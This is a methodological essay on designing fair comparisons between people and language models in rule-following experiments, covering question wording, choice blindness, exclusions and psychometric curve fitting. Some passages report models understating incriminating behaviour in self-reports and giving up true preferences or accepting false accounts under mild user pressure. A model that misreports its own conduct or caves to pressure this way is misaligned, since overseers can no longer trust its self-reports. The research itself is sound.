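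For the colour task, this suggests offering "it depends on the object" as an answer to the rule question and analysing the people who choose it separately. A "not sure" button for the drawings would be riskier. People are least confident when coverage is between 20% and 55%, which is also where their answers break their rules most often. If they used the button there, measured faithfulness would rise even though nobody was following their rule more closely.

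### Direct and indirect questions

An experimenter can also ask about a respondent's behaviour indirectly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared several ways of doing this with models. They measured the models' behaviour in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict it. In one evaluation, a model answers exam questions, a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, and the researchers record how often the model gives in. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

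The score for each question form is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across situations, such as different exam subjects. It is high if the model knows in which situations it is more likely to act in a certain way. These were the results when the models had only a description of the situation:

| Question form | What the model has to answer | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
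| Direct self-report | In how many of 100 such situations would you do this? | 0.04 |
| Value framing | In how many would you put value A before value B? | 0.09 |
| Generic agent | How often would a capable AI agent do this? | 0.16 |
| Paired comparison | In which of these two situations are you more likely to do this? | 0.22 |

Direct self-report did worst partly because models denied the behaviour altogether. For example, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give in to the user 0% of the time in every subject, so its answers gave no information about how the subjects differed. Direct self-reports were 19 percentage points too low on average across the evaluations, and 42 points too low in an evaluation of whether models misuse tools under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the generic and paired questions work better because the model doesn't have to state an incriminating rate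 for itself.

They also tried a survey technique that lets people admit to something without saying so directly. The respondent reports only how many items on a list apply, and the researcher compares the counts for lists with and without the sensitive item. For six of the models on four of the evaluations, the average correlation was 0.00, so deniability did not make the models' reports more informative.

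A colour threshold is not incriminating, so models have little reason to understate it. The results matter more for tasks such as lending or hiring, where a respondent may prefer not to admit which factors it weighs. A paired comparison is less useful for a threshold task, because knowing which of two apples a respondent is more likely to call red does not show where its answers change.

Researchers can also use the generic question to check whether a stated rule is really about the respondent. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test items, the correlation was 0.24 for predictions about themselves and 0.28 for predictions about AI agents in general. The models' predictions about themselves thus appear to reflect mostly a general idea of how AI systems behave.

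The same check would work in the colour task. After stating their own threshold, people could estimate the threshold of most other people, and a model could estimate that of most AI models. A simpler version needs only the existing human data. It compares how well each person's decisions fit their own stated threshold and that of a randomly chosen participant. If people's own thresholds fit no better than someone else's, their answers to the rule question contain little information about how they in particular decide. People's thresholds vary enough that their own could fit much better.

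### What psychologists expect of a verbal report

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) hold that researchers can use what people say about their own thinking as data if they explain how people produce these reports and how instructions and tasks affect the reports. In their model, people who think aloud put into words what they are attending to in short-term memory.

Someone who is asked for their rule before seeing any drawings has no colour decision in short-term memory to describe, so the answer to a rule-first question is more like a prediction or a commitment. Only the rule-last question asks for a report of past decisions, and many of those are several minutes old by then. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people said more, and revealed more about the steps of a decision, when they spoke during it than afterwards.

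Later work on unconscious influences produced a checklist that suits rule-following experiments. Researchers in that field often compare what people do with what they say influenced them. A mismatch may mean that people are unaware of an influence, or that the question was bad. In 1994, David Shanks and Mark St. John wrote that the question must ask about the information that drives the behaviour and be sensitive enough to bring out everything the person knows. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks use four criteria: reliability, relevance, immediacy and sensitivity.

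A reliable report should not be affected by things that don't affect the behaviour, such as a wish to please the experimenter. The colour study can't measure this in people because each person gave only one slider answer. For models, three of the four prompts raise doubts about reliability because the stated threshold changes with the drawing.

A question is relevant if it is about what the respondent really uses to decide. People who call an apple red when the colour reaches most parts of it don't have a percentage in mind, so the slider can't record their rule. An open question at the end, "How did you decide?", would identify them.

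The model arm has an advantage in immediacy. Under the decision-first prompt, a model states its rule straight after its decision, while a person in the rule-last group may have judged the relevant drawing ten minutes earlier. Asking some people for their rule after the first few drawings would reduce the delay.

Sensitivity requires good conditions for recalling the rule, which usually means giving the same cues as during the decisions. That is a reason to show a drawing with the rule question, but seeing a drawing makes models drift. One solution is to show everyone the same row of sample drawings, such as a pentagon at several levels from 0% to 100%. Respondents would see what the task looks like, and the cue could not favour any one level.

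Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that studies of this kind are only as convincing as their measures of what people know, and that these measures often fail the four criteria. Other commentators questioned the criteria themselves, as Shanks and Newell acknowledge in their reply, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*. The dispute is over how much evidence is needed to call an influence unconscious. A rule-following experiment can use the criteria without settling that dispute, because a question that fails them would produce apparent violations regardless of what people are aware of.

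### Stating a rule can change later decisions

Reporting may also affect behaviour, which psychologists call reactivity. The review *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* describes a meta-analysis of 94 studies. On average, thinking aloud alone did not change people's performance, but they performed better when they were also told to explain their thinking. The review adds that the effect may depend on the task. Asking for a rule is more like asking for an explanation than asking someone to think aloud, so some reactivity is likely.

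In the colour study, people who stated their rule first named the colour less often than the others at every level from 5% to 50% coverage, with all three kinds of drawing combined. They may have become more cautious after committing themselves to a high threshold.

For plain shapes with between 5% and 55% coverage, models named the colour most often under the image-first prompt and least often under the decision-first prompt. Stating a rule beforehand thus went with more colour answers in models but fewer in people. The comparison is rough because the models had the drawing in view when they stated the rule and the people did not.

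Researchers disagree about how a model's earlier statement affects its decisions when both are in the same chat. Gu and colleagues recommend a new chat for each question, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. But *Mind the Gap* gave each model its own ranking of values as a standing instruction to follow strictly, and this did not reliably improve the agreement between the ranking and the model's choices. Agreement rose modestly for a few models and fell for many, and it fell consistently for the Claude models.

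The experimenter can measure reactivity without a separate control group, because the rule-last group makes all its decisions before anyone mentions a rule. Any difference between its decisions and those of the rule-first group is an estimate of reactivity. The same comparison works for models, as long as those asked for their rule last judge a whole series of drawings before the question.

The following conditions would give both arms the same questions at the same points. The first three vary when the rule is asked for and what is in view, and the others can be added to any of those three.

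| Condition | People | Models | In the colour study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule first | Type a threshold before seeing any drawing | Same question in a new chat with no image | Both arms, but with different wordings |
| Rule last | Type a threshold after the final drawing | Same question after the same series of drawings | People after 90 drawings, models after one |
| Rule beside a drawing | One drawing with the question; coverage varies between people | One drawing with the question; coverage varies between chats | Models only |
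| Rule asked twice | Reworded question later in the session | Reworded question at the same point | Neither arm as a repeat within one session |
| Rule for others | Estimate the threshold of most people | Estimate the threshold of most AI models | Neither arm |
| Option to decline | "It depends on the object" | Same option | People had only the slider |

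## Giving people and models equivalent sessions

Even with the same drawings and the same questions, people and models can have very different sessions. These were the main differences in the colour study:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Three buttons, then a confidence rating from 1 to 10 | An open question |
| Drawings per session | 90, plus five attention checks | One per chat |
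| Their own rule | In memory, if they stated it first | In the chat, if they stated it first |
| Reasoning | Nobody asked for any | Told to reason step by step about the rule |
| Image | 512 by 512 pixels, on the person's own screen | The 512 by 512 file |
| Payment | £13.20 an hour | None |
| Exclusions | 10 of 183 people | None reported |

Some of these differences make people look more faithful than models, and others make them look less faithful. The experimenter needs to know which way each difference biases the comparison before deciding which to remove.

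### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) separates what a system knows (its competence) from what it does in a particular test (its performance). A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support, so they know more than their clumsy handling of toys shows.

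Making allowances can also support the conclusion that a difference is real. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language and not just a vocal tract suited to speech.

Firestone recommends three ways to make such allowances for machines: give machines human limitations, give people machine limitations, or give each group the version of the task that suits it.

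Nemitz and colleagues rely on this distinction when they attribute people's violations to poor estimates of coverage. They don't explain the models' violations the same way, because the larger models estimated coverage well. That is reasonable only if nothing else about the sessions stopped the models from applying their rules. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that a task's side demands can hide what a model can do. In the colour task, one such demand is working out that "white" is an acceptable answer.

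A difference that remains after these allowances may still be shallow. Firestone's example of a deep difference was that image-recognition networks could not learn to judge whether two shapes are the same. Those networks had at most six layers and were trained on a million images. Funke and colleagues trained a larger standard network that learned the task well from 28,000 images.

### Buttons and open answers

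People in the colour study chose between white, the test colour and a distractor colour that was not in the drawing. Models answered the question "What color is the [object] in the image?" in their own words. Nemitz and colleagues list no answer options for models and don't explain how they sorted replies into "white" and the test colour. Anyone who reruns the study should first look for the sorting rule in the released code.

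The buttons gave people a hint. If someone holds up a line drawing with a few red patches and asks what colour the apple is, "red" is a natural answer, because the paper is white anyway. A "white" button next to a "red" one suggests that the question is about which colour predominates. Models didn't get this hint, so the format may partly explain why they named the colour at lower coverage than people did.

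The format can't explain the whole gap, because models' decisions resembled people's when they answered the same open question about circles and pentagons. However, the wording may be more misleading for familiar objects. Unlike "What color is the pentagon?", "What color is the strawberry?" can sound like a question about strawberries in general, which may be why some models answered with a color when the drawing had none.

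Firestone describes an experiment he ran with Zhou that shows how much answer options can matter. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People wouldn't describe the patterns that way, but the networks could only choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from a few labels on that list, they picked the network's label more often than chance.

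The obvious remedy is to give people and models the same three options in shuffled order. Asking a small group of people the open question would also help. If they call a 20% red apple "red" as often as the models do, the buttons caused much of the original difference.

The experimenter should write a rule for sorting open answers before seeing any data. Mixed replies, such as "white with red patches", are difficult to sort. The experimenter can put them in a separate category and report faithfulness twice, counting them first as the test colour and then as white. If 10% of the replies at some coverage level are mixed, the two figures for that level will differ by 10 percentage points.

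### Practice and memory of earlier drawings

After twenty drawings in random order, a person has probably seen some that are nearly empty and others that are nearly full. A 30% red apple may then look rather white by comparison. A model that sees one drawing per chat can't make that comparison. People therefore get practice at the task even without practice trials or feedback, and this could make them name the colour less often than models do. Lampinen's work on nested sentences suggests that a little practice can change results a lot, since a few examples in the prompt removed the human advantage.

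The colour study's data allow a rough check of whether people's answers shift during a session. People who stated their rule last began with no history, much like a model in a new chat, and their first four drawings came before the first attention check. If half of the 173 people were in this group, those drawings provide about 350 answers to compare with the same people's later ones. That is enough to detect a large overall shift, but with about 27 answers at each of the thirteen levels, the margin of error at a single level would be as much as 19 percentage points.

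When collecting new data, the experimenter can also show a model all 90 drawings in one chat, in the order that a particular person saw them. The model then sees the same range of drawings as the person, but it can also reread its earlier answers word for word, which a person can't do. Using both single-drawing chats and the long chat is useful because, if a model makes the same decisions in both, the mismatch does not matter for that model.

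### Who can look up the rule

Someone who sets a slider to 60% at the start may have forgotten the number ten minutes later. The colour study's website did not let people go back to check, but models that stated their rule first still had it in the chat when they named the colour. Forgetting makes people look less faithful, so this mismatch favours the models.

Models still followed their stated rules less faithfully than people did. Nemitz and colleagues report that models were least faithful when they had stated a rule without seeing a drawing, although that rule was still in the chat when they answered. Lack of access to the rule therefore can't explain why models did worse, and helping people remember their rules would probably widen the gap.

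An experimenter can measure the effect of having access to the stated rule by varying that access for both people and models. Half of the people see their own rule above every drawing ("You said: at least 60%") and the others rely on memory. Half of the model chats include the model's rule, and the others are new chats without it. At the end, the people who relied on memory type the number they think they gave. If they remember 50% instead of 60%, the experimenter can score their decisions against both numbers and see how many violations come from forgetting.

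It is fair to compare people and models when both can see their rules. When the rule is hidden, the conditions are harder to match, because a person still has some memory of the rule while a model in a new chat has no record of it.

### The choice-blindness study

A 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows how large the effect of access can be. They asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. Many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

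Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same trick on people who rate chatbot replies, a job that produces training data for AI models. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of replies and picked the better one. For ten of the pairs, they then had to explain their choice on a new page, which showed one reply under a heading that said they had selected it. In four of those ten cases, it was the reply they had rejected. The page had no "A" or "B" label and did not show the other reply.

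People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one about the planet Venus. After the swap, they praised the other explanation, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, as "specific and accurate".

Failing to object is not the same as failing to notice. Wu had language models, backed by a manual check, sort the written explanations by the reply they seemed to describe:

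| The explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that this is not the reply the person chose | 18 | 9% |
| Fits the reply the person really chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fits the swapped reply on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Is too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

Overall, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of them may have noticed it during the task and decided that a website error was not worth mentioning. Whether they noticed matters for judging if people know what they chose, but Wu argues that it makes no difference to AI training, because a wrong label enters the data either way.

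Wu then tested fifteen models on 200 pairs. Each model chose a reply and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model that it had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A", when it had picked B) and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false account in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%.

By these figures, most models seemed to know their own choices far better than people do, but each model could still see both replies, its choice and its reasons in the chat, so it only had to reread them. In a second version, Wu had the models first answer with only a label, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The rate rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six still caught nearly every false account. Even in this version, a model could have caught the error by checking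 the single letter it had written.

The two arms were therefore different tests:

| What the respondent can look at | People | Models | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both replies, the choice and the reasons | Not tested | Nine of fifteen accept at most 1.5% | Reading a record |
| Both replies and the choice | Not tested | DeepSeek-R1 accepts 51.7% | Reading a shorter record |
| One reply, with no record | No objection to 91% | Not tested | Memory, which a model in a new chat doesn't have |

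The simplest way to make the two sessions comparable is to let people see their original choice and reasons while they write the explanation. They would then probably object far more often. Testing models without any record would be less informative, because a model in a new chat could only judge whether it would pick this reply now. That measures how stable its preferences are, not whether it knows what it chose before.

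The scoring differed too. Wu's raters counted a swap as undetected unless the person explicitly said the reply was the wrong one. For models, a swap could count as detected, accepted or ambiguous. The human figure would be 21% instead of 91% if it included only explanations that clearly fit the swapped reply.

GPT-4o-mini sorted the models' replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted them again as a check. They agreed on 95.8%, which sounds better than it is. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. Kappa is

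κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. With these figures, *p*<sub>e</sub> comes to about 82%, so the two sorters would have agreed on most replies even by chance. Experimenters who let a model sort open answers about colour should report kappa as well as the percentage.

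Models also accepted false accounts more readily when their original preference was weak. In the colour task, access to an earlier answer or rule may similarly matter most in the middle range of coverage, where decisions are hardest.

Second, Wu also told models their true choice but urged them to reconsider, saying that the other reply was much better. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across thirteen models, as a coding error had spoiled this condition for the other two. Models that corrected a false record thus gave up a true preference under mild pressure. Any follow-up question about a stated rule should therefore be neutral, such as "You said 60%. Is that still your rule?", and identical in both arms.

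### Time and room to reason

People in the colour study took 13.6 minutes on average for 96 items, or about 8.5 seconds each, including the confidence rating. That is long enough to look at a drawing and click, but not to count patches. Models could write a paragraph before answering, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it compared its estimate of the apple's red area with its threshold. Writing out the comparison probably makes a rule easier to follow, so this mismatch also favours the models.

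Equal time limits would not solve the problem because, as Funke and colleagues point out, the time an image stays on screen has no direct equivalent for an algorithm that keeps no state from one moment to the next. The experimenter can instead vary how much room both people and models have to reason. Some people type an estimate of the coverage and their rule before each answer, while others just click. Some model chats ask for the same two numbers, while others ask for one word. If typing the numbers raises faithfulness in both groups, comparing people who clicked with models that reasoned would underestimate how faithful people are relative to models.

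A model that gives a one-word answer may still have reasoned, because some models reason before their visible reply. The experimenter should record the reasoning setting, the maximum reply length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is. Wu, for example, ran all models at temperature 0, limited replies to 500 tokens (short pieces of text), and removed the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B from the chat.

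### Fatigue and payment

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that researchers can give an algorithm many trials without worrying about fatigue. People get tired, and careless clicks near the end of a session make them look less faithful. Because the colour study shuffled its drawings, comparing each person's first thirty answers with their last thirty would show whether this happened. If it did, the experimenter can shorten the session or compare people and models on the early answers only.

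Payment also affects how carefully people answer. Nemitz and colleagues budgeted 20 minutes per person, which comes to £4.40 at their hourly rate. If the fee is fixed, someone who finishes in ten minutes earns twice as much per hour as someone who takes the full twenty. The researchers mention no bonus for accuracy, and it is not obvious what one should reward, since the colour questions have no correct answers.

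The experimenter could pay people extra for each decision that matches their own rule. They would then try harder, but the experiment would measure whether they can follow the rule instead of whether they normally do. Payment doesn't apply to models, so the closest equivalent is an instruction such as "Apply your rule exactly". Testing people and models both with and without this encouragement would distinguish what they can do from what they normally do. If a model breaks its rule without the instruction but keeps it with the instruction, it is able to follow the rule but doesn't do so under the ordinary prompt.

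### Image size

Each image in the colour study is 32 patches wide. Each patch is about 2 millimetres across if a phone displays the image 6 centimetres wide, and almost 5 millimetres if a laptop displays it 15 centimetres wide. People can easily see patches of either size, so screen size is unlikely to hide the colour, although it might change how much of the object seems coloured. Wu admitted only people with desktop computers, while Nemitz and colleagues mention no such requirement.

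How images are displayed matters more when the stimuli are subtler. Tiny changes to an image can make a network mislabel it while people notice nothing, and some researchers took this as evidence of a deep difference between human and machine vision. Firestone describes how Elsayed and colleagues designed changes that would fool networks even when the image was first passed through a simulated human retina. People could see the changes that succeeded, and when briefly shown an altered picture of a cat, they tended to call it a dog.

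In the colour task, the experimenter can record the size at which each person saw the drawings and send the models the same images at two sizes. Asking both groups "Is there any red in this drawing?" when coverage is 5% would test whether they can see the patches at all.

### Excluding respondents

Nemitz and colleagues excluded eight people for choosing the distractor colour too often and two for failing an attention check, leaving 173 of 183. Careless people tend to give answers that don't fit their rules, so removing them makes the human group look more faithful. The effect here is small, because including the ten would lower the human average by only 2.7 points even if they were 50 percentage points less faithful than the others.

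The same filter could remove far more model data. A model that sees one drawing per chat has no session to exclude, but the experimenter can build sessions by grouping its answers into the sets of 90 that people saw. Suppose a model names a colour other than white or the test colour in 2% of its answers, perhaps by calling a red patch "pink". If these errors occur at random, 54% of its sessions will contain at least two and fail the filter. Nemitz and colleagues describe their rule both as "two or more" distractor choices and as "more than two". Under the second version, the model would lose only 27% of its sessions.

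Excluding anyone who names a colour for an uncoloured drawing, such as calling a blank apple "red", would be even more damaging. GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B named a colour for 15–25% of blank familiar objects. With three such drawings per session, these models would fail at least once in 39–58% of their sessions. Excluding those sessions would remove much of the effect of expectation that the study set out to measure. An exclusion rule should use separate items, such as "Press the green button", and never the behaviour under study. The experimenter should apply it to both arms and report the results with and without exclusions.

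Unexplained gaps in the data deserve the same attention. Nemitz and colleagues used a *t*-test with 145 degrees of freedom to compare the thresholds of people who stated their rule first with those of people who stated it last. A standard test with that many degrees of freedom includes 147 people, 26 fewer than the final sample. The other statistics they report for this comparison also fit 147 people. They don't explain why the other 26 are missing.

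An experiment can lose model trials for reasons that don't apply to people. Wu lost 3.1% of model trials overall, but 31% of Command-A's, because of content moderation. The lost trials are unlikely to be a random sample. If a model refuses certain items, the experimenter should also calculate the human result without those items.

### Checklists for comparisons

Funke and colleagues offer a checklist of five points. It concerns vision, but each point applies to rule-following:

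1. Isolate the property of interest. People and models differ in many ways at once, so a gap between them does not identify its own cause.
2. Align the conditions, and state the differences that remain.
3. Distinguish a mechanism that is sufficient for a result from one that is necessary. A respondent can match its stated rule without using it.
4. Test whether the result holds for other tasks and stimuli.
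5. Resist human bias, both in the design and in the interpretation.

Their case studies show why similar scores aren't enough to establish that people and a model share an ability. In one, people and a network had to tell closed outlines from open ones. People scored 88% and the network nearly 100%, but the network's score dropped almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines. A rule-following experiment could similarly replace red patches with red stripes and check whether each group's faithfulness stays the same.

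Another case study shows that aligning conditions can require different stimuli for people and machines. Earlier researchers had cropped photographs to the smallest size at which people could still recognise the object. Cropping slightly further reduced recognition by 71 percentage points in people but only 14 in machines. When Funke and colleagues instead started from the smallest crops that a network could recognise, cropping slightly further reduced the network's recognition by 99 points.

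In the colour task, a drawing with 50% coverage is below the threshold of a person who says 60% but above that of a model that says 30%. Giving each respondent drawings at equal distances from its own stated threshold, for example 10 and 20 points above and below, would make the difficulty more similar. All respondents should also see a common set of drawings, so that researchers can notice differences in their thresholds.

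For the human arm, *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and the test conditions, including the resources they could use. The description of those resources now has to cover AI tools.

### Who the people are

Participants in the colour study lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, spoke fluent English and had no diagnosed colour vision deficiency. This group suits questions about coloured drawings, but its results may not hold for people who apply rules for a living, such as loan officers, who may have more practice at keeping to a stated criterion. To compare a model with loan officers, an experimenter should recruit loan officers.

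Online recruitment adds a newer problem: the person may not be the one answering. A participant can ask an AI model for help or let an AI agent complete the whole survey. If a share *k* of the human sessions really come from a model that behaves like the one under test, then

observed gap = (1 − *k*) × true gap

With *k* at 10%, a true gap of 30 points would appear as 27. This contamination makes people and models seem more alike, so it can hide a difference but is unlikely to create one. However, if the AI that produced some of the human answers is better at following rules than the model under test, the contamination could make people look more faithful than they are.

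The colour study's uncoloured drawings happen to provide a check on whether human participants used AI models to answer. Suppose models had answered 10% of the human sessions, or about 17, and named colours for blank objects as often as GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B did. With three blank familiar objects per session, those sessions should contain between 8 and 13 colour answers. Nemitz and colleagues report a human rate of 0%. This is evidence against heavy use of those three models, at least if they behave the same way when they have buttons to press, but not against use of Claude Opus 4.6, whose rate was also 0%, or of newer models.

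Ordinary attention checks offer little protection, because an AI agent can read an instruction and follow it. Wu used stronger measures: a Cloudflare widget that screens out bots, software that looked for suspicious browsers and response patterns, and a ban on copying and pasting. These should stop simple scripts and make it less convenient to use a chatbot's answer, but a participant can still retype the answer, or pass the bot check and then let an agent take over.

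Behaviour that differs between people and models is more useful as a warning sign of AI help than as a reason to exclude participants. For example, people tend to overestimate how much of a picture a colour covers, while GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 estimate it closely. If many participants gave nearly exact estimates for ten drawings in a row, the experimenter would have reason to suspect AI help. Excluding those participants would be a mistake, though, because removing everyone who resembles a model guarantees that the rest will differ from models.

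The safest check is to run a smaller group in a laboratory, where the experimenter can see who is answering. If the laboratory group differs from the unsupervised group in its estimates, response times or faithfulness, the experimenter should rely on the laboratory results until the cause is clear.

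## Estimating the observed threshold and scoring decisions

An observed threshold is easy to estimate if the decisions are perfectly orderly, as Ines's were when she switched from "white" to "red" between 20% and 30% coverage. Most people's decisions are less orderly. A person may call one 30% apple red and the next one white, so the experimenter needs a method that produces a single number and shows how uncertain it is.

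### Fitting an S-shaped curve

Psychologists who study perception use a psychometric function, a curve that relates the strength of a stimulus to the probability of an answer. A common version for yes-or-no answers is

*P* = *g* + (1 − *g* − *l*) / (1 + exp(−*b*(*x* − *a*)))

| Symbol | Meaning in the colour task |
|---|---|
| *x* | Coverage, in percent |
| *P* | Probability of naming the colour at that coverage |
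| *a* | Midpoint of the rise, the usual estimate of the observed threshold |
| *b* | Steepness of the rise |
| *g* | Probability of naming the colour however little there is |
| *l* | Probability of answering "white" however much colour there is |

Suppose Ines judges three drawings at each of the colour study's thirteen levels. She calls none of them red up to 20%, one of the three at 30%, two at 40% and all of them from 50% upwards. A fitting program finds the values of *a* and *b* that make these 39 answers most probable. With *g* and *l* set to zero, the midpoint *a* is about 35% and the steepness *b* is about 0.24. The curve rises from a probability of 10% to 90% over 4.4 / *b* points, which is about 18 points here.

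The midpoint *a* is the 50% point only when *g* and *l* are equal. Take a model that names a colour for 20% of blank objects and never misses a fully coloured one, so that *g* is 0.2 and *l* is 0. At *a*, it names the colour 60% of the time. It reaches 50% at

*x*<sub>50</sub> = *a* + ln((0.5 − *g*) / (0.5 − *l*)) / *b*

With a steepness of 0.1, that is 5 points below *a*. *Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions* uses the 50% point and calls it the point of subjective equality. Either definition works, but the experimenter has to use the same one for people and models.

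Other curves have traps of their own. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) estimates how faint a pattern a model can detect, from ten yes-or-no answers per condition. It uses a Weibull curve:

*P* = 1 − exp(−(*c* / α)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *c* is the pattern's contrast, and α and β set the position and shape of the curve. At *c* = α the probability is 63%, so the researchers calculate the threshold, the 50% point, separately. This curve also starts at exactly zero, so without an added *g* it can't describe a model that calls a blank apple red.

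Perfectly orderly answers cause a different problem. If Ines answers the same way every time at each level and switches once, between 20% and 30%, the best-fitting curve is infinitely steep and every midpoint in that range fits equally well. The program may still print a precise-looking number, but the experimenter should report the range from 20% to 30%. Answers this orderly will occur often with three answers per level, and with models at temperature 0, which tend to repeat the same answer to the same drawing.

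### Stray answers

People occasionally press the wrong button, and one slip can change the fitted curve a lot. If Ines's curve has a midpoint of 35% and a steepness of 0.24, the probability that she calls a fully red apple "white" is about one in six million. If she does so once, the program flattens the whole curve to make that answer less improbable. The midpoint moves only to 37%, but the steepness falls to 0.09, which makes Ines seem unsure over a range of 50 points.

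Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, give a similar example with far more data. An observer completes six blocks of 50 trials and makes a single mistake in the easiest block. That mistake lowers the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if the fitted model doesn't allow for slips. If it does, the slope barely changes, to 1.062.

They recommend letting the program estimate the rate of slips, called the lapse rate, but only between 0 and 0.06. They think a higher rate usually means that something went wrong in an ordinary perception experiment. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the estimated rate, because slips are rare and most of them can't be seen in the data. The rate is estimated to protect the estimates of threshold and slope.

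In yes-or-no tasks, the same argument applies to the bottom of the curve. A cap of 0.06 on both *g* and *l* would be reasonable for people in the colour study, but capping *g* would be a mistake for models, because four of the five named a colour for blank familiar objects far more than 6% of the time. With the cap, the program would have to fit those answers with a flatter or shifted curve. The experimenter should leave *g* free for models and report it as a result.

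Catch trials, which have an obvious answer, give a more direct estimate of the lapse rate. *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes them as a way around the problem that a single wrong answer doesn't show whether the person was paying attention. Fully coloured drawings can serve as catch trials in both arms, but blank apples can't, because a model that calls one red has not lapsed. The estimate is rough for any one person. In *Psychophysics with children*, one error in 16 catch trials corresponded to a lapse rate of 12.5%. Each participant in the colour study saw only about seven fully coloured drawings, so it makes more sense to estimate one lapse rate for the whole group.

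### Fixed levels or adaptive ones

The colour study used thirteen values of coverage, fixed in advance. An adaptive method instead chooses each drawing based on the previous answers. *Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of interoceptive psychophysics* (Courtin, Ehmsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used one, the psi method. A program starts with a grid of possible thresholds and slopes and a probability for each combination. Before each trial, it calculates which stimulus is expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the threshold and slope. It presents that stimulus, updates the probabilities after the answer, and repeats.

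Adaptive methods save trials, and a program that can colour a drawing to any percentage could easily supply the stimuli, but showing drawings only near the threshold can make the estimates less precise. In *The psychometric function II* (2001), Wichmann and Hill simulated experiments with seven arrangements of six stimulus levels. The two arrangements with no level that observers got right at least 95% of the time gave confidence intervals more than twice as wide, on average, as the best ones. Moving one level from 75% correct to 95% correct narrowed the interval for every quantity they estimated, because the fitting program estimates the threshold from the whole curve and answers at the ends help constrain that curve.

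The ends of the curve matter for the lapse rate too. The documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, warns that researchers very commonly let the lapse rate vary without collecting data where the curve is nearly flat, for example by using the original psi method and then fitting a curve with a free lapse rate. If an experimenter uses adaptive trials, a curve fitted afterwards is still better than the running estimate. In the simulations in *Psychophysics with children*, fitted curves gave less biased thresholds than two common shortcuts, even when the fit assumed no lapses.

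A stronger reason to use fixed levels when measuring rule-following is that the faithfulness rate depends on which drawings a respondent sees. Someone who states a threshold of 60% but switches at 33% breaks the rule at 40%, 50% and 55% on the study's thirteen levels, for a faithfulness rate of 77%. If an adaptive program showed the same person equal numbers of drawings at 25%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 45%, three of the five levels would produce violations and faithfulness would fall to 40%. The program would also show different drawings to respondents with different thresholds. An experimenter who wants both measures can add adaptive trials for the threshold and score faithfulness on the fixed ones alone.

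The thirteen levels in the colour study cover the ends well but are sparse where most people switch. The only level between 20% and 40% is 30%. Adding 25% and 35% would halve the interval in which a typical person's threshold could lie.

### Three answers per level

Each participant judged 39 objects in expected colours, or about three at each of thirteen levels. According to Wichmann and Hill, a typical data set in perception research has 4 to 10 levels with 20 to 100 trials at each. In their simulations, even 120 trials were too few for reliable thresholds and slopes under some arrangements of levels. Those simulations used a task in which guessing is right half the time, so each trial of a yes-or-no task gives more information. Even so, 39 answers give only a rough estimate of a person's threshold and very little information about the slope.

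For Ines, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 7 points either side of 35%. Wichmann and Hill advise against such formulas because they are accurate only for large data sets. They recommend the parametric bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. Fit the curve to the real answers.
2. Use the fitted curve to simulate a new set of answers at the same levels, with the same number of trials.
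3. Fit a curve to the simulated answers and note its threshold.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the thresholds is the confidence interval.

Resampling the real answers would work badly here. If all three answers at 50% coverage were "red", every resample at that level would also contain three "red" answers, as if Ines could never answer otherwise. The parametric version also fails when all the answers up to one level are the same and all the answers from the next level on are the opposite. The fitted curve is then infinitely steep, so every simulation reproduces the same answers and the interval has zero width. In that case, the interval should be the gap between those two levels.

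An experimenter can combine the three kinds of drawing to get about seven answers per person for most levels. This is defensible for people because their answers did not differ detectably between the kinds, but it would be wrong for models because their answers did differ.

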